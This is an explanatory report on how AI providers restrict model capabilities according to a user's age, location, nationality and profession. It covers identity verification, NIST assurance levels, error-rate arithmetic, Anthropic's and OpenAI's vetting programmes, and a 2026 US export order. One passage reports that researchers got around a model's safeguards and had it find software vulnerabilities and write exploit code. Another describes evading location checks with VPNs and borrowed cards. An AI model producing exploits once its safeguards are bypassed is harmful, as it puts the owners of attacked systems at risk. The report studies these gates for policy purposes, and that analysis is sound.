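# How AI access controls depend on knowing a user's location, nationality, age and legal status

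## What the rules ask about a user and what a provider knows

AI companies restrict some of their models' capabilities based on who the user is. Many safeguards on chat assistants depend only on the text of a request. By late 2026, access to the strongest models from Anthropic and OpenAI, the makers of Claude and ChatGPT, also depends on facts about the user such as age, country, nationality, employer and profession. Some of these limits come from law and others from the companies' own safety policies. Either way, the company has to learn something about someone it usually knows only as an account and a network address.

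Suppose four people ask a chat assistant, in the same words, how to grow a particular virus in the laboratory. A good answer would have the same scientific content for all of them. One is a virologist whose institute has passed the provider's vetting. Another is 15. A third is asking on behalf of an employer under US sanctions, and the last has opened the website without an account.

Anthropic offers one model under two names: Claude Fable 5.1 for the general public and Claude Mythos 5.1, with looser safeguards, for vetted users. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, when someone asks the public version a life-science research question, the system passes it to an older, less capable model rather than refusing it. This is called a fallback. The newer *Claude Mythos 5.2* is also open only to organisations that have gone through Anthropic's verification programmes.

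For the 15-year-old, the result depends on the company. Claude is for adults, and Anthropic's *Age assurance on Claude* says the company disables accounts that show signs of belonging to a minor. ChatGPT accepts users from 13 with a parent's permission. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* says the teen version reduces graphic violence, risky viral challenges, and sexual or violent roleplay, among other things. OpenAI doesn't include virology in its examples, so the teenager would probably meet the same biology safeguards as any unvetted adult.

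A US provider generally may not serve the sanctioned company at all, whether it asks about the virus or a cover letter. The provider cannot tell whether the anonymous visitor is a second virologist, another teenager or another employee of the same company. People in supported regions can use ChatGPT without signing in, according to OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT*. When OpenAI introduced this option in April 2024, with *Start using ChatGPT instantly*, it applied stricter filters to everyone who had not signed in. The programmer Simon Willison noted that OpenAI promised blocks "in a wider range of categories" but gave no details.

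### A decision with two inputs

A capability gate is a rule that lets only some users reach a given model or function. It takes two inputs, what someone requests and who is requesting it, and returns an answer, a fallback or a refusal. An attribute is the fact about the user that the result depends on.

Some access controls ignore either the user or the request. A list of supported countries applies regardless of what the user asks. The biology safeguards on Claude Fable 5, the public model before 5.1, were classifiers, small automated AI systems that check requests and outputs for dangerous content. They did not consider who was asking, and at launch they blocked almost every biology question, including those from doctors and students. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* announced a retrained classifier that cut the number of biology requests sent to a weaker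 model by about 85%. Questions about lab results and symptoms then mostly got through, but those about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model.

Better classifiers will probably not close that gap, because the same text can be benign or harmful. Making a live vaccine, for example, requires growing the pathogen the vaccine is meant to stop. Anthropic adds that sophisticated attackers know how to make dangerous work look like ordinary research, so a classifier that lets a vaccine developer through will also let through someone who copies the developer's phrasing.

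Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026) conclude in *Know Your Scientist* that a provider should ask whether it trusts the user as well as whether the output is dangerous. Their model is "know your customer" (KYC), the banking practice of verifying customers, screening them against lists and monitoring their activity. Research institutions would vouch for their own scientists. The proposal keeps content screening and adds monitoring of behaviour over time, since an initial check cannot detect gradual misuse. It covers specialised tools for designing proteins and genomes, which few people outside research have reason to use. The case is weaker for a general assistant, because most people who ask one about viruses are patients, pupils or curious people with no institution to vouch for them.

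Information about the user is also harder to obtain than the request. A provider receives the whole request, *r*, but never observes the user's attribute, *a*. It has only some evidence of that attribute, *e*, such as a network address, a typed birth date or a photograph of a passport. A legislator or safety team can write a rule in terms of *r* and *a*, but an engineer has to implement it using *r* and *e*. When the evidence is misleading, the gate makes one of two errors. A false acceptance lets through a user whom the rule excludes, and a false rejection blocks a user whom the rule permits.

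### Four kinds of rule

Export controls limit the transfer of goods, software and technology to particular countries and people. Whether they apply can depend on a user's location, and also on citizenship and immigration status, because US law treats releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country (a "deemed export").

Sanctions forbid dealings with named people, companies and governments, and often with businesses they own. The provider therefore has to know who the customer is and, if the customer is a business, who owns it, whatever the conversation is about.

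Limits on advanced biology come largely from the AI companies' own safety policies, though Anthropic has developed its access programme with the US government. They apply only to certain requests and depend on a user's profession, institution and purpose.

Child-protection rules keep minors off a service or limit them to a restricted version. These rules depend on age, often only on whether the user is under 18, and a provider can apply them without learning anyone's name.

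### Attributes that are easy to confuse

Everyday terms, especially "foreign user", blur the differences between location, residence, citizenship and immigration status. For example, a researcher with Indian citizenship might live in Boston on a temporary work visa and be spending the week at a conference in Singapore. An access control based on network addresses would place the researcher in Singapore. US export rules instead depend on whether the researcher is a "foreign person", which for an individual means someone who is not a US citizen, a US permanent resident or a protected person such as a refugee. The researcher is currently a foreign person but would stop being one on becoming a permanent resident, even with the same citizenship, address and job. An American living in Shanghai is not a foreign person, despite living abroad.

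Age looks simple by comparison, since it has one true value and changes on a known date. Whether someone is on a legal list depends on a government document, which can change overnight without the person doing anything. Feldman and colleagues would have biology providers check at least three US lists, which serve different laws and carry different consequences: the Treasury's Specially Designated Nationals, the State Department's Foreign Terrorist Organizations and the Commerce Department's Entity List. Ownership is an attribute of an organisation, and an employee who signs up for an account may not know who ultimately owns the firm.

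Confirming a user's profession involves several facts. For an organisation to get access to OpenAI's biology models, *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires a verifiable identity, an affiliation, authority to apply on the organisation's behalf and a research purpose that fits the institution's mission. A real virologist may meet some of these requirements but lack the authority to apply. Proof of profession for one purpose also does not carry over to another. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* offers free and discounted subscriptions to laboratories whose principal investigator passes a verification step, but says the Fable models will still block professional biology questions from biologists and chemists on the plan.

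Intent is the most important user attribute under the biology rules, but no document records it. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*, citing the *New York Times*, reported in September 2026 that Anthropic had cut off several users without knowing whether they were trying to make a weapon. The company acted because the users had reportedly got around geographic restrictions and taken steps to hide the purpose of their work. That conduct seems a reasonable ground for suspicion, but any conclusion about intent is still an inference. An access programme makes a similar inference in advance when it accepts a declared purpose and a credible employer as evidence of good intent.

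### What a provider holds by default

A provider receives some data even from a signed-out visitor. OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026) lists the network (IP) address, the browser and its settings, the type of device and the time of each request. OpenAI uses the address to work out a general area, which helps it spot unusual logins and improve answers. Enforcing a rule that forbids service in a particular territory requires a more accurate location than these uses do.

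A free account adds a name, contact details and a date of birth, all of which the user types in. It also builds up a history, which OpenAI uses to predict whether an account holder is under 18, from signals such as general conversation topics and the times of day the person is active. A paid subscription adds payment details and transaction records.

A provider may know little more about an API developer, who connects a model to other software through a programming interface, than about a paying subscriber unless it asks for more information. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* lists what OpenAI may require before a developer can use certain models or features: the organisation's legal name and address, a tax or registration number, official documents and, separately, an identity check on an individual. None of this information describes the end users, the developer's customers who type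 the requests and whom the provider may never see.

When a user is a company's employee, the provider's contract is with the employer. Administrators of a ChatGPT business account can control their colleagues' accounts and read what is in them. Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* (2024), since replaced, described the employer as the legal "controller" of the personal data in work accounts, which Anthropic only processes. The provider may have little more than a work email address, while the employer's personnel department knows the employee's job and, in the United States, has checked their right to work.

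| What the provider holds | What it can support | Why the support is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Network address | Rough current location | A virtual private network (VPN) substitutes another location; travellers look like residents |
| Device type, time zone, browser settings | Location; sometimes a returning user | Users can change the settings, and families share devices |
| Name typed at sign-up | A first comparison with legal lists | A user can type any name, and many people share one |
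| Email address | Employer, if the address is on a company domain | It shows control of a mailbox; a personal address says almost nothing |
| Phone number | Country of residence | People keep old numbers after moving, or rent new ones |
| Declared birth date | Age | A child can type an adult's date |
| Payment details | Country of residence; a payer's name | The card may belong to a parent or employer, or come from a former home country |
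| Contract and company records | The customer's name, address and line of business | They say little about the person at the keyboard, and may not name the ultimate owner |

Nothing in the table establishes citizenship or immigration status. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* recounts that in June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, wherever those people were, and that the company switched both off for every customer. Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use* attributes this to the company having no immediate way to verify who its users were. Under a new privacy policy that took effect on July 8, Anthropic may ask people to confirm their age or identity, according to its *Updates to our Privacy Policy*. The change covers consumer accounts, but not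 business plans or the developer platform.

### Identifying, verifying and authenticating

When the default information is too weak, a provider can ask for proof. "ID check" can mean several different operations, and a provider that uses the wrong one may collect a lot of personal data without learning what the rule requires it to know.

Identifying someone means establishing which real person they are. The *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) from NIST, the US standards agency, divide this into three steps. The service first collects enough information to single out one individual among the people it serves. It then confirms that the documents are genuine and the details accurate, and finally that the applicant is the person to whom the documents belong. NIST uses "identity verification" only for the final step, while AI companies use it for the whole process. Anthropic's *Identity verification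 on Claude* describes a process in which a user photographs a physical government document and may have to take a live selfie. NIST's procedure covers only people. Organisations need a separate check, which is why OpenAI separates business verification from identity verification and sometimes asks for just one.

Verifying a single attribute, such as age, can require much less information. A Claude user whom Anthropic suspects of being under 18 can take a selfie for Yoti, an outside firm that estimates age from the face. Anthropic receives only a pass or a fail, so it learns whether the user is probably an adult but not who the user is. OpenAI learns somewhat more from a similar firm, Persona, which gives it a date of birth or an age estimate but not the identity document itself.

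A provider can also identify a person and still lack the attribute it needs. OpenAI's identity check for developers accepts passports, but also driving licences, residence permits and employment authorisation cards from supported countries. This is sensible for tying an account to a real person, but it would not be enough to apply a rule about nationality. A driving licence generally does not state the holder's citizenship, and a residence permit shows that someone may live in a country, not that they are its citizen.

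Authentication applies when someone returns to an existing account. A glossary from the Digital Government Hub, quoting NIST, defines it as proof that someone possesses and controls the "authenticators" bound to an account, such as a password or a security key. It can succeed even if nobody has identified the account's owner, or if the wrong person is typing, for instance because the virologist lent a friend the login. A provider that verifies a user once and only authenticates from then on is assuming that the same person still uses the account and that the verified attribute still holds, although researchers change jobs and governments add companies to lists. OpenAI's biology programme contractually requires the customer to report any material change to what it said in its application, and to report suspected unauthorised access within 24 hours.

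## Choosing how much proof to ask for

A provider that needs more than its default data has to decide what to ask for and whom to ask. Stronger proof usually stops more ineligible users, but it also costs more, excludes people who lack the right papers and creates sensitive records.

### Evidence, from a typed claim to an institution's word

The weakest evidence is a self-declaration, such as a typed birth date or a ticked box, because it is easy to lie. Asking for one will still deter some people who would rather not lie, and a false declaration gives the provider clear grounds for closing the account later. For the same reason, OpenAI's access programme for security professionals includes legal attestations among its controls, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*.

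Network and payment signals are somewhat harder to fake, because the user has to rent a VPN or borrow a card. NIST treats most such signals as warnings of fraud, not proof of identity. Its guidelines require identity services to look for blocklisted proxies and network addresses, and recommend checking whether a phone number has recently moved to a new device. A provider can turn some of these signals into evidence, though. Banks check their customers' identities, so NIST accepts a bank account as "fair" evidence, its lowest grade, if the user can show control of it. One test is to send the account a tiny payment and ask the user to report the amount.

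A government photo document with a live selfie is stronger proof. The document check is meant to catch forgeries, and the selfie to catch someone using another person's real passport. NIST does not let a service verify identity through personal questions, whose answers other people may know.

Business registration is evidence about an organisation. Anthropic asks for a legal name, an address and a registration number. Many company registers are public, so anyone can copy these details, and a representative also has to show photo ID. The provider then knows that a real person has named a real company. To confirm that the person works there, it needs further evidence, such as a call to the company's switchboard. Forrester's *OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models* predicted that OpenAI's check on organisations would require developers to prove their affiliation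 and tie each developer to a single organisation.

An institution can vouch for facts that no government document records, such as a person's job or current project, and programmes for biologists depend heavily on this. NIST similarly lets an "applicant reference" vouch for the identity of someone without enough documents, or for details such as their address. The service must verify the reference's identity to at least the level it wants for the applicant, since otherwise someone with a false identity could vouch for many other false identities. NIST does not cover using references to prove eligibility for a status or benefit, so a provider that relies on a university to say who is a virologist has to write its own rules about which universities to trust and what they must check.

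The table sets out what each kind of evidence can establish about a user, assuming that the evidence is genuine.

| Evidence | Identity | Age | Citizenship | Permanent residence | Current location | Job or profession |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-declaration | Claim only | Claim only | Claim only | Claim only | Claim only | Claim only |
| Network and payment signals | Weak | Weak | No | No | Approximate | No |
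| Driving licence and selfie | Usually | Usually | No | No | No | No |
| National identity card and selfie | Yes | Yes | Usually | No | No | No |
| Passport and selfie | Yes | Yes | One citizenship; there may be others | Not in another country | No | No |
| Permanent resident card and selfie | Yes | Yes | Not reliably | Yes, in the issuing country | No | No |
| Business registration and a representative's ID | Representative only | Representative only | Depends on the ID | Depends on the ID | Registered address only | Shows that the organisation exists, not who works there |
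| Institution's word | If the institution checked | If the institution checked | If the institution checked | If the institution checked | No | Yes, if the institution is reliable |

Some documents can prove that a rule does not apply to someone, but not that it does. A US passport shows that its holder is not a foreign person under the export rules, but an Indian passport does not show that its holder is one, because the holder may also be a US permanent resident. A provider that asked only for passports would wrongly exclude all permanent residents in this position.

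### Assurance levels

The NIST guidelines define three identity assurance levels (IALs), which grade how confident a service can be that an account belongs to a particular real person. Below them is a category with no identity proofing, where the service does not have to link the account to anyone. An ordinary chat account, opened with an email address, is in this category.

IAL1 requires one piece of evidence, either a "strong" document such as a driving licence or a "fair" one that has a photograph or can be checked digitally. The service collects the person's core attributes, normally name, birth date, address and a government identifier such as a licence number, and compares them with the issuer's records or another credible source. It then confirms that the evidence belongs to the applicant, for example by comparing faces or sending a code to an address linked to the evidence. This level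 is meant to stop automated mass sign-ups and invented identities.

IAL2 requires either two documents, at least one of them strong, or a single "superior" one, which carries data that the issuer has digitally signed. These checks are also meant to stop stolen documents and basic forgeries. IAL3 requires the same evidence, but the applicant must be on site with a trained agent attending, either in the same room or by video link to a kiosk that the service controls. The service also keeps a biometric sample, such as a face image or fingerprint. A chat service with hundreds of millions of users could hardly require IAL3, though a programme with a few hundred vetted people might.

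The same document can count towards different levels depending on how the service reads it. Modern passports contain a chip with signed data. If the service reads the chip and verifies the signature, the passport is superior evidence and is enough for IAL2. If it only photographs the main page, the passport counts as strong evidence and the applicant needs a second document.

These levels measure confidence in a user's identity, not whether the user is eligible for a service. NIST's list of core attributes does not include nationality, and the guidelines leave each service to decide who is entitled to use it. A provider could put every user through IAL3 and still not know which of them were foreign persons, unless it also collected that information. The levels also don't cover later logins. Digital Government Hub's *NIST Digital Identity Guidelines* lists separate scales for authentication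 and for federation, in which one service relies on another's login. An account can therefore have a weak password even if its owner's identity was carefully verified.

### How an accurate check can block mostly eligible people

Suppose a provider has 1,000,000 accounts, and 1,000 of them belong to people a rule excludes. The provider checks everyone, catching 95% of the ineligible users and wrongly failing 1% of the eligible ones. These figures are invented.

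The check stops 950 ineligible users and misses 50. It also blocks 1% of the 999,000 eligible users, which is 9,990 people. Of the 10,940 users it blocks, only 8.7% are ineligible. Eligible users outnumber ineligible ones by 999 to 1, so a 1% error rate among them accounts for most of the blocks.

More generally, let *p* be the share of accounts that are ineligible, *s* the share of those that the check catches, and *f* the share of eligible users that it wrongly fails. The share of blocked users who were really ineligible is then

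*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

With *p* at 0.1% and *s* at 95%, most blocked users would be ineligible only if *f* fell below about one in 1,050. Raising *s* to 100% instead would increase the ineligible share of blocked users just slightly, from 8.7% to 9.1%.

Checking fewer people helps much more if the provider can choose them well. Suppose its monitoring flags 10,000 accounts, including 600 of the 1,000 ineligible ones, and the provider checks only the flagged accounts. Or it might check only users who request a risky capability, say 20,000 people, of whom 400 are ineligible.

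| Who has to pass the check | Ineligible users stopped | Ineligible users not stopped | Eligible users blocked | Share of blocked users who were ineligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000,000 accounts | 950 | 50 | 9,990 | 8.7% |
| 10,000 flagged accounts | 570 | 430 (30 passed, 400 never flagged) | 94 | 85.8% |
| 20,000 users requesting a risky capability | 380 | 20 passed; 600 never asked | 196 | 66.0% |

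Checking only flagged accounts cuts wrongful blocks by 99%, but 430 ineligible users keep their access instead of 50. Most of the 430 go unchecked because the monitoring never flagged them, so a better document check would hardly reduce the number.

The 600 users in the last row count as misses only if the rule forbids serving them at all, as sanctions generally do, and the provider has then missed 620 people. If the rule restricts only the risky capability, those 600 have not reached anything forbidden, and the provider has missed 20. A check at the point of request therefore suits biology or cybersecurity limits much better than it suits sanctions.

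These results depend on the check working equally well on every group, which is unlikely. Someone who badly wants a restricted capability may buy a good forgery or pay another person to take the selfie. If the check caught only half of the 400 ineligible users who asked for the risky capability, 200 would get through, and about half of the people it blocked would be eligible.

Allowing repeat attempts can nearly eliminate wrongful blocks, but it also lets more ineligible users through. Suppose the provider checks everyone, each user can try three times, and the results are independent. An eligible user would fail all three attempts about once in a million. An ineligible user would have a 14% chance of passing at least once, and about 143 of the 1,000 would get in. Real attempts are not independent, since a damaged licence will keep failing and a forgery that passes once will probably pass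 again. Anthropic lets users try several times, and its help page attributes most successful retries to a better photograph or a different document. Some other checks are stricter, such as OpenAI's occasional requests for ID to confirm that a user is eligible, which allow no exceptions to the process, according to *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?*

### Defaults for unknown users

Unless a provider checks everyone, it needs a default for users it knows little about. It can allow their requests, refuse them or give these users reduced capabilities.

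The choice between allowing and refusing depends on the odds and on the cost of each error. Let *p* now be the chance that an unknown user is ineligible, *A* the harm done by serving an ineligible user, and *R* the harm done by turning away an eligible one. Refusing does less harm than allowing when

*pA* > (1 − *p*)*R*.

If one in 1,000 unknown users is ineligible, refusing all unknown users is better only if wrongly accepting an ineligible user does more than 999 times as much harm as wrongly refusing an eligible one.

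Few everyday requests come near that ratio, so allowing them makes sense when no law forbids it. The provider can still check accounts that later attract suspicion. Refusal makes sense when one mistake could be extremely harmful and few eligible people need the capability. OpenAI, for instance, gives unapproved users no access to its specialised cybersecurity models. A provider must also refuse by law once it knows that a customer is under a sanction that bars all service, because even a weaker model would be a service. But treating every unknown user as sanctioned would close the product to the public, so the provider needs some way to screen them.

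Reduced capability is usually the best default when only one part of what a model can do is dangerous. The provider can send the request to an older model or apply stricter filters. This lowers *A* considerably, and an eligible user loses less than they would from a refusal. It works badly if the weaker model can also do the dangerous task, or if an eligible user needs the withheld capability, as a vaccine researcher might.

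Users also need to know when they are getting the reduced version. Anthropic limits how much Claude Fable 5 helps develop rival frontier language models. In June 2026, after criticism that it was silently downgrading some requests, the company told Fortune (2026) that it would make these safeguards visible. Flagged requests would openly fall back to an older model, Opus 4.8, and developers using the API would receive a reason for each refusal. Without notice, an eligible user has no reason to offer proof and may assume a poor answer is the model's best.

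### Anthropic's identity check on Claude

Anthropic began asking some Claude users for identity documents in April 2026. A spokesperson said the checks applied only to a small number of cases in which activity suggested fraud or abuse (Business Today, 2026). The company's help page lists broader triggers: a prompt may appear when someone tries to use certain capabilities, as part of routine integrity checks, or under other safety and compliance measures. The page does not list those capabilities, so users cannot tell in advance which requests will lead to a check.

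Anthropic's July privacy policy for consumer accounts is no more specific about what triggers verification. It refers to "certain circumstances" but, as Techzine noted, doesn't explain them. According to SC Media, a company spokesperson said that only a small subset of users would have to verify, those whose accounts Anthropic had flagged but not banned, and that the check would give them a way to appeal.

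An appeal of this kind makes a mistaken flag less harmful, because an eligible user has a way to clear it. How well it works depends on the reason for the flag. An identity document can dispel a suspicion that an account is fake or belongs to a child, but it cannot show that someone had a good reason to ask about malware.

Anthropic requires an original, unexpired document, such as a passport, driving licence or national identity card, but does not always ask for a selfie. Persona runs the check and holds the images. Anthropic rejects photocopies, screenshots, student cards, employee badges and digital documents such as mobile driving licences. Rejecting digital documents probably simplifies the process, but it also excludes signed credentials, the type of evidence NIST grades highest.

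One photo document and a selfie are roughly the evidence that NIST requires for IAL1. To meet that level fully, the service would also have to compare the user's details with the issuer's records or another credible source, which Anthropic's help page does not mention. When Anthropic does not ask for a selfie, the check offers much less protection against someone using a borrowed document.

A user who passes the check can still lose the account. An earlier version of Anthropic's page listed reasons the company might ban someone after verification, including being under 18 and having created the account from an unsupported location. A document with a birth date can establish a user's age, but not where they opened the account.

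By August 2026 Anthropic had added business verification, in which the organisation's representative may also have to take a selfie. The company has not published which business plans or capabilities require this.

### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

Security professionals often need help with tasks that would be criminal if someone else did them, such as writing code that exploits a flaw to prove the flaw is real. OpenAI created Trusted Access for Cyber to give vetted people and organisations models that refuse fewer of these requests. It launched the programme in February 2026 with automated identity checks, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*, and later added tiers for members who did more to prove they were defenders. The current tiers are Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, which The Stack covered when they came out in August.

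Blue is for defensive work such as analysing malware and checking that a software fix works. It reduces refusals on several general models, including GPT-6 Sol, but the more powerful GPT-6.2 Astra keeps its standard safeguards. Red covers penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission, and the development of exploits. It reduces refusals on Astra too and gives access to a specialised model, GPT-5.6 Cyber. A newer specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, needs separate approval. OpenAI accepts individual applications only for Blue. Red is for approved organisations and a few individuals who have been granted exceptions.

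Individual applicants must be at least 18, have a paid plan and secure their account before they can start the identity check. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* says the check is run through Persona and uses a government document, KYC checks and other signals such as the condition of the user's device. Passing it is not enough for approval, because OpenAI also considers the intended use, the risks and whether the applicant can strengthen security more widely. Organisations go through a separate review and may not have to put each employee through an individual check.

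The account-security rule addresses the risk that, after a member's one-time check, someone else will use their login. It requires individual members to have a passkey stored on a physical security key. A passkey is a cryptographic credential that replaces a password. The physical key holds a secret and uses it to answer a new challenge at each login without revealing the secret to the website, so a thief who tricks the member into visiting a fake login page gets nothing reusable. The secret has to stay on the physical key, so OpenAI does not accept passkeys that sync between a person's phone and computer, as many do. OpenAI also checks signed information from the key about its model.

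Mitchell (2026) reported in *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for cyber access* that the rule OpenAI announced in July gave members until September 1, 2026 to comply or return to default model access. Yubico (2026), which makes such keys and sells an OpenAI-branded version, announced on September 1 that the requirement had taken effect. OpenAI's programme overview gives existing individual members until October 1, so the company seems to have allowed them an extra month.

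The rule makes it much harder to steal a verified account or share its password, but it does not stop a member from handing the key to a colleague or typing in requests for someone else. It also creates a risk for careful users, because members must turn on Advanced Account Security, which disables passwords and ordinary email recovery. Anyone who loses every sign-in method and every recovery key may lose the account permanently.

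OpenAI can also withdraw access if a member turns the setting off or no longer has a qualifying key. The member must then fix the problem, repeat the identity check and reapply. Even approved members start with standard safeguards on newer models and have to turn Daybreak on for the work that needs it. This default limits what an intruder could do, though one who controls the account could presumably turn Daybreak on too.

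OpenAI has also had to undo some of its own approvals. According to its troubleshooting page, the company found a technical fault in its verification process, removed access from the affected Blue accounts and asked their owners to reapply under the current requirements. It apologised but did not promise to restore anyone's access. A provider can make such a correction without rechecking every member only if it knows how each account passed. NIST requires identity services to record this, including the type of document, its issuer and the methods used to check it.

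## Applying limits by country and nationality

Some access rules depend on where a user is, and others on the user's nationality. A list of supported countries limits access by location, so it treats everyone in a country alike, including visitors, and no longer affects them once they leave. A limit by nationality still applies when a person moves to another country, and it can block one person while allowing a colleague in the same office. The US order that led Anthropic to switch off Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026 limited access by nationality.

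### Checking where a user is

Providers usually start with the user's network address. Internet companies receive addresses in blocks, and commercial databases match each block to a country and often a city. The lookup is almost instant and requires no action from the user, so a provider can repeat it with every request. It usually identifies the correct country for a home connection. It is less reliable for an employee whose company routes all its traffic through another office, or a traveller whose phone sends data through an operator back home. If the user connects through a VPN, the lookup finds the location of the VPN server instead of the user's.

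Billing details are a second clue to a user's location, because the first digits of a card number identify the issuing bank and so normally a country. Someone in an unsupported country will usually find it harder to get a foreign card than to rent a VPN. But a card shows where a person banks, which may not be where the person is, and free users have no card on file.

A provider learns most by comparing the user's IP address with their payment card. If both point to the same supported country, most providers would let the user in. A US address with a card from an unsupported country could mean a recent immigrant, a tourist or someone evading the block. Rejecting every mismatch would shut out people who move or travel, but ignoring mismatches would let in anyone with a VPN. A sensible compromise is to check other signals, such as the device's time zone and the account's login history, and ask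 for documents only if those also look wrong, though a determined user with a VPN and a borrowed card will still get through.

Even a perfect location check would not enforce a limit by nationality. Suppose a multinational has 6,000 employees in the United States, 600 of them on temporary work visas, and 4,000 employees abroad, 100 of them US citizens. A check that admitted only people in the United States would let in the 600 foreign persons and shut out the 100 Americans.

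### Exports that do not cross a border

The main US controls on commercial technology are the Export Administration Regulations. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers them under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The regulations cover goods, software and "technology", which roughly means the information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. An ordinary export sends an item out of the United States. A reexport moves it from one foreign country to another, and an in-country transfer changes who uses it or what it is used for within a foreign country.

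A deemed export occurs when a foreign person receives technology or source code inside the United States. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the relevant country is the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. An engineer born in Iran who later became a Canadian citizen would therefore count as Canadian. Applying the ordinary rule requires knowing whether someone is a foreign person and, if so, which country they count as belonging to.

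Citizenship alone does not determine whether someone is a "foreign person", since US permanent residents ("green card" holders) and protected refugees are not foreign persons. Someone with both French and US passports is a US citizen, whichever passport they show. In everyday English, though, a green-card holder is a "foreign national", the term Anthropic and most news reports used for the people the June order covered. A provider that took the term literally would have blocked millions of permanent residents the law allowed it to serve.

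Most export controls begin as published rules. An is-informed letter lets BIS tell a single company, confidentially, that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that the requirement takes effect at once, without the usual public notice and comment, and that BIS had earlier used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary licence applications, but BIS does not need their formal approval to send a letter. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee in July that the letter to Anthropic had gone through no interagency review (S&P Global, 2026). This speed is useful in an emergency, but it may leave a company only hours to build a control it has never needed before, from wording that few people have checked.

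### The June 2026 order

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Like their 5.1 successors, they were one model under two names, and Mythos went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

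Anthropic and the government disagreed about how much the bypass mattered. An administration official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the government had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the bypass made a cyber weapon operable. Anthropic later reported that every model it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

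On June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), he told the company to apply for an individual licence before any export, reexport or in-country transfer of the two models, including deemed exports, and threatened civil and criminal penalties. The company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) described this as an order to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees.

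Anthropic switched both models off for everyone that day and left its older models running. The company later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the order had taken effect immediately and that it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". US citizens in the United States lost access even though they needed no licence. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that was testing the models, also lost access, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

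Two weeks later, on June 26, Lutnick partly relaxed the order for Mythos 5. In a letter seen by Axios, he dropped the licence requirement for organisations on an attached list, for their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign employees (*Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). He reserved the right to change the list at any time and kept the restrictions on Fable 5. Quartz (2026) reported that the approved group included roughly 100 companies and federal agencies.

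In a letter on June 30, Lutnick lifted the requirement for both models, including for deemed exports. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the letter. Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1. Reports that the models came back on June 18 with nationality checks are wrong. The Next Web still described both as offline on June 24, and Anthropic's posts confirm the later dates.

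Anthropic announced no nationality check when it restored access. It had trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, and Commerce's AI testing centre had examined the safeguards. The new classifier also flagged more harmless coding requests. The dispute began with a limit on who could use the model, but it seems to have ended mainly with tighter restrictions for all users.

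### Whether a prompt and its reply are an export

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two legal grounds Lutnick cited. The Export Control Reform Act lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The regulations also let BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will be diverted to military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia. This second ground does little to explain why a Canadian programmer needed a licence. The law firm calls it unprecedented to base a worldwide requirement on these grounds.

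Both grounds also assume that Anthropic exports something when a person uses its model. Critics of the order doubt this because the user only sends and receives text, while the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, stay on the provider's servers. In *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026), Reddie describes what crosses the border as "access to capability rather than possession of technology".

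The regulations give the critics considerable support. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code, and BIS explained in a 2016 rule that the mere possibility of access does not count, because it does not reveal the technology. BIS also said in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. All three opinions were still on BIS's website when Mayer Brown wrote about the order at the end of June.

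No court has ruled on the order, and the most developed arguments for it come from outside commentators. One argument concerns distillation, in which a rival sends a model an enormous number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. If foreign laboratories can copy a model's abilities this way, giving them access may amount to giving them the technology. Anthropic can't easily dismiss this risk, since it has accused foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek of distillation.

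The Harvard Law Review essay answers with a comparison to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. The deemed-export rule excludes object code, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the human-readable source code from it with a lot of work. The comparison is useful but limited, because the exclusion covers only releases inside the United States, and sending controlled object code abroad can still be an export. A bigger weakness of the distillation argument is that it depends on volume. The answers to ten questions about a contract couldn't train a rival model, so the argument supports limits on mass querying much better than a ban on every foreign person.

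The government has a stronger argument based on the model's replies. Since "technology" includes information necessary to develop or use controlled items, Rozenshtein suggests that it arguably covers some of a model's outputs, such as those that would enable a cyberattack. The provider has clearly released the output, because the user receives it. But this argument covers only dangerous replies. To justify cutting off all foreign access, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not reliably stop such replies, which the two sides disputed. The letter also named the models as the controlled items, not any category of output.

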